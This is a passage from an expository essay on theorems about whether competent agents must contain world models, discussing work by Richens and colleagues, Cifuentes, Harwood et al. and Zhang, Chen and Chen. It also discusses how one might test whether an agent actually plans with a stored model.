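For *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 101, which allows fifty attempts, the error is at most about 0.07 when δ = 0.1 and 0.22 when δ = 0.9. An agent with δ = 0.9 may be only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best policy, but its choices still narrow down *P*. If its δ stayed at 0.9 up to depth 1,001, the bound would fall to 0.07.

The bound allows large relative errors for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, fifty attempts will probably all fail, so even an optimal agent would always bet on "at most *k*". It would behave the same way on these goals if the event were impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth need not learn about such transitions.

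### Immediate goals and a test with planning agents

The proof needs goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent whose goals all refer to the state right after its first action. To be optimal, this agent has to know which action gives the best chance of success, but not what that chance is. In their example, all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects are, and nobody can use the policy to bound any of those probabilities.

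They conclude that an agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a world model. That is true of their kind of model, but such an agent's policy can still depend on the environment. If the agent always presses red to reach a certain state, we can infer that red is at least as likely as green to lead there. We can't infer the probabilities themselves, which could both be close to 0 or both close to 1.

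Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption for any δ below 1. The method still worked fairly well. With goals up to depth 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the agents with the least training and 0.031 for those with the most.

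However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to plan, although the recovery method had access only to the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that the researchers had built in, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

The remaining errors probably came from the agents themselves. Ten thousand steps give roughly a hundred observations of each state-action pair, and each pair had at most five outcomes. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from a hundred observations gives an average error of about 0.03.

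### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Real agents often act partly at random and can't see everything around them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

An agent that tosses a coin to choose its first press achieves at least half the best possible success rate on each of these choices, whatever *P* is. The observer can't learn anything from it, so the proof for random policies requires δ to be below 1/2. She also has to know how likely the agent is to press each button, and looks for the value of *k* at which red becomes more likely. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the bound is looser. For *P* = 0.5, fifty attempts and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

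The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals have no time limit. The agent has to choose well only on its first press. After that it can press buttons at random, since it will eventually press red at position 0 as often as the task requires, and each of those presses works with probability *P* whether or not the agent can see the light.

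The goals in this version still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without any sign that it has. If the goals referred to the agent's observations, its policy could be optimal in some environments without depending on the transition probabilities. Cifuentes also suspects that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

The original goals are also very long when written out. The goal "at most 25 successes in 50 attempts" covers more than 600 trillion different sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that a choice between two sequences is enough, if one is a run of successes and the other a run of failures.

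If an action succeeds with probability 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is about 0.34, and the chance of four is about 0.24. An optimal agent will therefore prefer three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. The observer can infer from these two choices that the probability of success is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than in the original theorem for an agent with a fixed failure rate. Cifuentes proves this for deterministic agents with δ below 1/2.

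### How much an ordinary policy reveals

Few people would train an agent to make a button fail a set number of times. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find such goals unnatural and instead consider an agent that maximizes a single ordinary reward. Each state has a fixed reward, and not all states have the same reward. The agent may maximize its total reward over a fixed period, a total that gives later rewards less weight, or its long-run average reward.

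They measure what an observer learns about the environment from finding out which policy is optimal. At the start, she considers all possible sets of transition probabilities equally likely. With *N* states and *m* actions, there are *m*<sup>*N*</sup> policies that choose an action from the current state alone. If we take an environment where one policy is best and swap the effects of two actions in some state, the policy with the same swap becomes best. Every policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and ties are so rare that they don't affect the calculation. Finding out the best policy leaves the observer with one part in *m*<sup>*N*</sup> of the environments she started with, which is a gain of exactly

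*N* log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits.

For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. Such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the observer still knows very little about most of them.

The formula also holds for an agent that maximizes only the next step's reward, as long as it might start in any state. This is compatible with Richens and colleagues' result about immediate goals. With two actions, learning which is better in a given state rules out half of the possible environments but doesn't limit any one probability.

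A policy that takes the same action in every state carries as many bits as any other, even though it ignores its environment, because the observer also knows that the policy is optimal. If she didn't know how well it worked, she would learn nothing from it. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form a model inside the agent would take. Their proof doesn't cover agents that have memory, act at random or fall short of the optimum.

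### Adapting to a changed environment

An agent that can achieve new goals in a familiar environment may still fail when the environment changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that adapting well to a large set of changes requires a causal model. The model is exact if the agent is optimal and approximate if the agent falls slightly short of optimal performance.

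A causal model contains more than transition probabilities. Suppose a dial beside the light always shows the light's position. The transition probabilities for the pair are the same whether the light drives the dial or the dial drives the light. An agent that knows these probabilities can plan for any goal in this environment. But if someone holds the dial still, the agent can't predict what the light will do unless it knows which drives which. Richens and colleagues conclude from a similar example that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals.

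### Determining a model and using one

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that the policy *determines* the transition probabilities to within some error. No policy could be this successful in two environments whose probabilities differed by much more than this error. The result concerns the whole function from goals and observations to actions, however the agent computes it. An agent that looked up its actions in a huge table, like Block's conversation machine, would therefore contain a model in this sense. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

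A table covering every goal would be far too large to build because, according to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. But the proof uses only a small number of them. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 possible transitions, and a test with fifty attempts needs fifty entries for each transition, or 100,000 in total. A table of that size, with "red" or "green" in each entry, would be enough if the agent also had a routine for getting from state to state.

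This small table contains the probabilities in a fairly strong sense. The entries for each transition are green up to some value of *k* and red from there on, and the point where the color changes gives the estimate of that transition's probability. So the table is a list of probabilities in a clumsy notation, which a very simple decoder can read.

It differs from a working model in how the agent uses it. The agent never steps through future states to make a choice, and changing one entry changes its choice for only one goal. If the agent instead computed all its choices from a stored value of *P*, changing that value could affect every goal that involves pressing red at position 0.

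Richens and colleagues also infer that the model must be present in a network's activations, because the policy is a function of them. But the activations at any one moment needn't contain the model. In a single run, the network receives one goal, and its first action shows only whether *P* is likely to be above or below some value, so its activations don't have to carry anything more precise. The full estimate comes from many runs with different goals, so it is a property of the network's weights. A probe trained on the activations from ordinary tasks might never find it.

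Whatever we mean by "contain", if there is too little experience to estimate the transition probabilities, there is also too little to train an agent that reliably achieves these goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that "model-free" training, in which designers don't build in a model, can't avoid the difficulty of learning how the environment works. Their theorem supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the trained agent will predict anything before it acts.

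### How much the assumption supplies

A sceptic could object that achieving the goals already requires the agent to have information about the transition probabilities. To choose correctly between "at most seven" and "more than seven" successes in ten attempts, an agent must in effect judge whether *P* is above or below about 0.7. Assuming that it chooses well is then close to assuming that it has this information. Harwood and colleagues describe success at these goals as equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The agent that presses buttons at random after its first press illustrates this, since only that first press has to be right.

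The observer also contributes to the estimate by working through the values of *k*, finding where the agent's choice changes, and dividing by the number of attempts. This procedure gives a number for any policy. For an agent that always pressed red, it would give 0 for every transition. If the red button were repaired so that it always worked, the observer would still get 0.7 from an agent that kept its old policy.

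These cases help to separate what the agent and the assumption each contribute. The number 0.7 comes from the policy, because the procedure has no other input, and without the agent the observer couldn't find *P* at all. The assumption that the agent is competent gives her a reason to believe the number. It seems acceptable for that reason to come from an assumption rather than from the policy, since a model can be false, and we need some evidence about the environment to know whether it is.

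Richens and colleagues defend starting from competence by noting that researchers can measure it, whereas many theories of agents simply assume that agents have models. Unlike Savage, they do not require the agent's preferences to be consistent. They also consider a version in which the agent does well according to its own model, which may be wrong. The same procedure then recovers that model, but this version has to assume that the agent has one.

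Their defence answers the charge that they assume their conclusion, but it is weaker against the complaint that they assume a lot. An agent could do everything its designers want and still be very bad at betting on how many times out of fifty a button will work, in which case the theorem would guarantee nothing about it. If the agent were optimal for some ordinary reward, we could use Harwood and colleagues' result instead, but that guarantees only 46 bits of information about an environment with 20 states and 5 actions.

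### Recovering variables inside a network

To prove something about a network's internal states, we have to make assumptions about the network itself as well as about how well it performs. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) take this approach in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, where they study hidden variables that generate the data a network receives. They assume that each variable is either 1 or −1 and that the data determine all the variables. They then ask when the network's internal representation will contain those variables rather than a scrambled version of them.

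We can describe a counter that stores its number in two switches, each set to 1 or −1, in at least two ways. One description gives the value of each switch. Another gives the value of the left switch and the product of the two, which is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Both contain the same information, because the value of the right switch is the value of the left one times the product. Success at a task is no reason to prefer one description over the other, since a network can compute any answer from either.

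The two descriptions differ in how easy they make particular tasks. Zhang, Chen and Chen measure the complexity of a function by its *degree*, the largest number of variables it multiplies together. Reporting the right switch has degree 1 under the first description and degree 2 under the second, while the degrees are reversed for reporting whether the switches agree.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a network finds the solution with the lowest total degree, counting both its internal representation and the functions that compute answers from it. A separate representation can lower this total when there are many tasks, because its degree is counted only once for all of them, but it never does so for a single task. If all possible tasks are equally likely, however, every representation that keeps all the information gives the same total on average.

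The result changes if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables come up slightly more often. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the most economical representation has one component for each hidden variable, though the components may be in any order and some may have the opposite sign. The network computes all its answers from this representation, so the components affect those answers, unlike the IDLE COUNTER's number, which is idle.

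This is a much stronger conclusion about the inside of a system than anything Richens and colleagues prove, but it has limits. The proof requires some tasks whose answer is one of the hidden variables, although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that it could often do without them. The representation must also have exactly as many components as there are variables. The network's architecture matters too, because some building blocks make simple functions complicated to implement, and the simplest solution may then scramble the variables. The theorem describes only the simplest solution, which real training may not find. The result also gives only a state model, because the variables describe what produced the data and not what happens next.

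### From competence to mechanism

To reach a similar conclusion about Richens and colleagues' agent, we would first have to assume that it can't store a separate answer for each goal. It might have too little memory, or it might have to decide what to remember before it learns its goal, as the regulator in Wentworth's theorem must. Different goals would then have to draw on shared information.

That information still might not take the form of transition probabilities. A compact agent could store how likely it is to achieve various kinds of goal from each state, and pick the action most likely to succeed without predicting what would happen next. To rule this out, we would have to assume that training favours transition probabilities over other compact solutions, much as Zhang and colleagues assume a preference for low degree.

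Even then, we wouldn't know whether the agent runs through possible futures before it acts. We could assume that it does, but then the theorem would no longer be evidence for it. To find out, researchers could look inside the agent. If they found where it stored the value of *P*, they could change that value from 0.7 to 0.2 and give the agent various goals that involve pressing red at position 0. An agent that plans with this value should then choose as if the button had become less reliable, even for goals the researchers hadn't used to locate the value. They would also have to look for intermediate steps in which the agent represents the states it expects to pass through, and check that changing those steps changes its choice.
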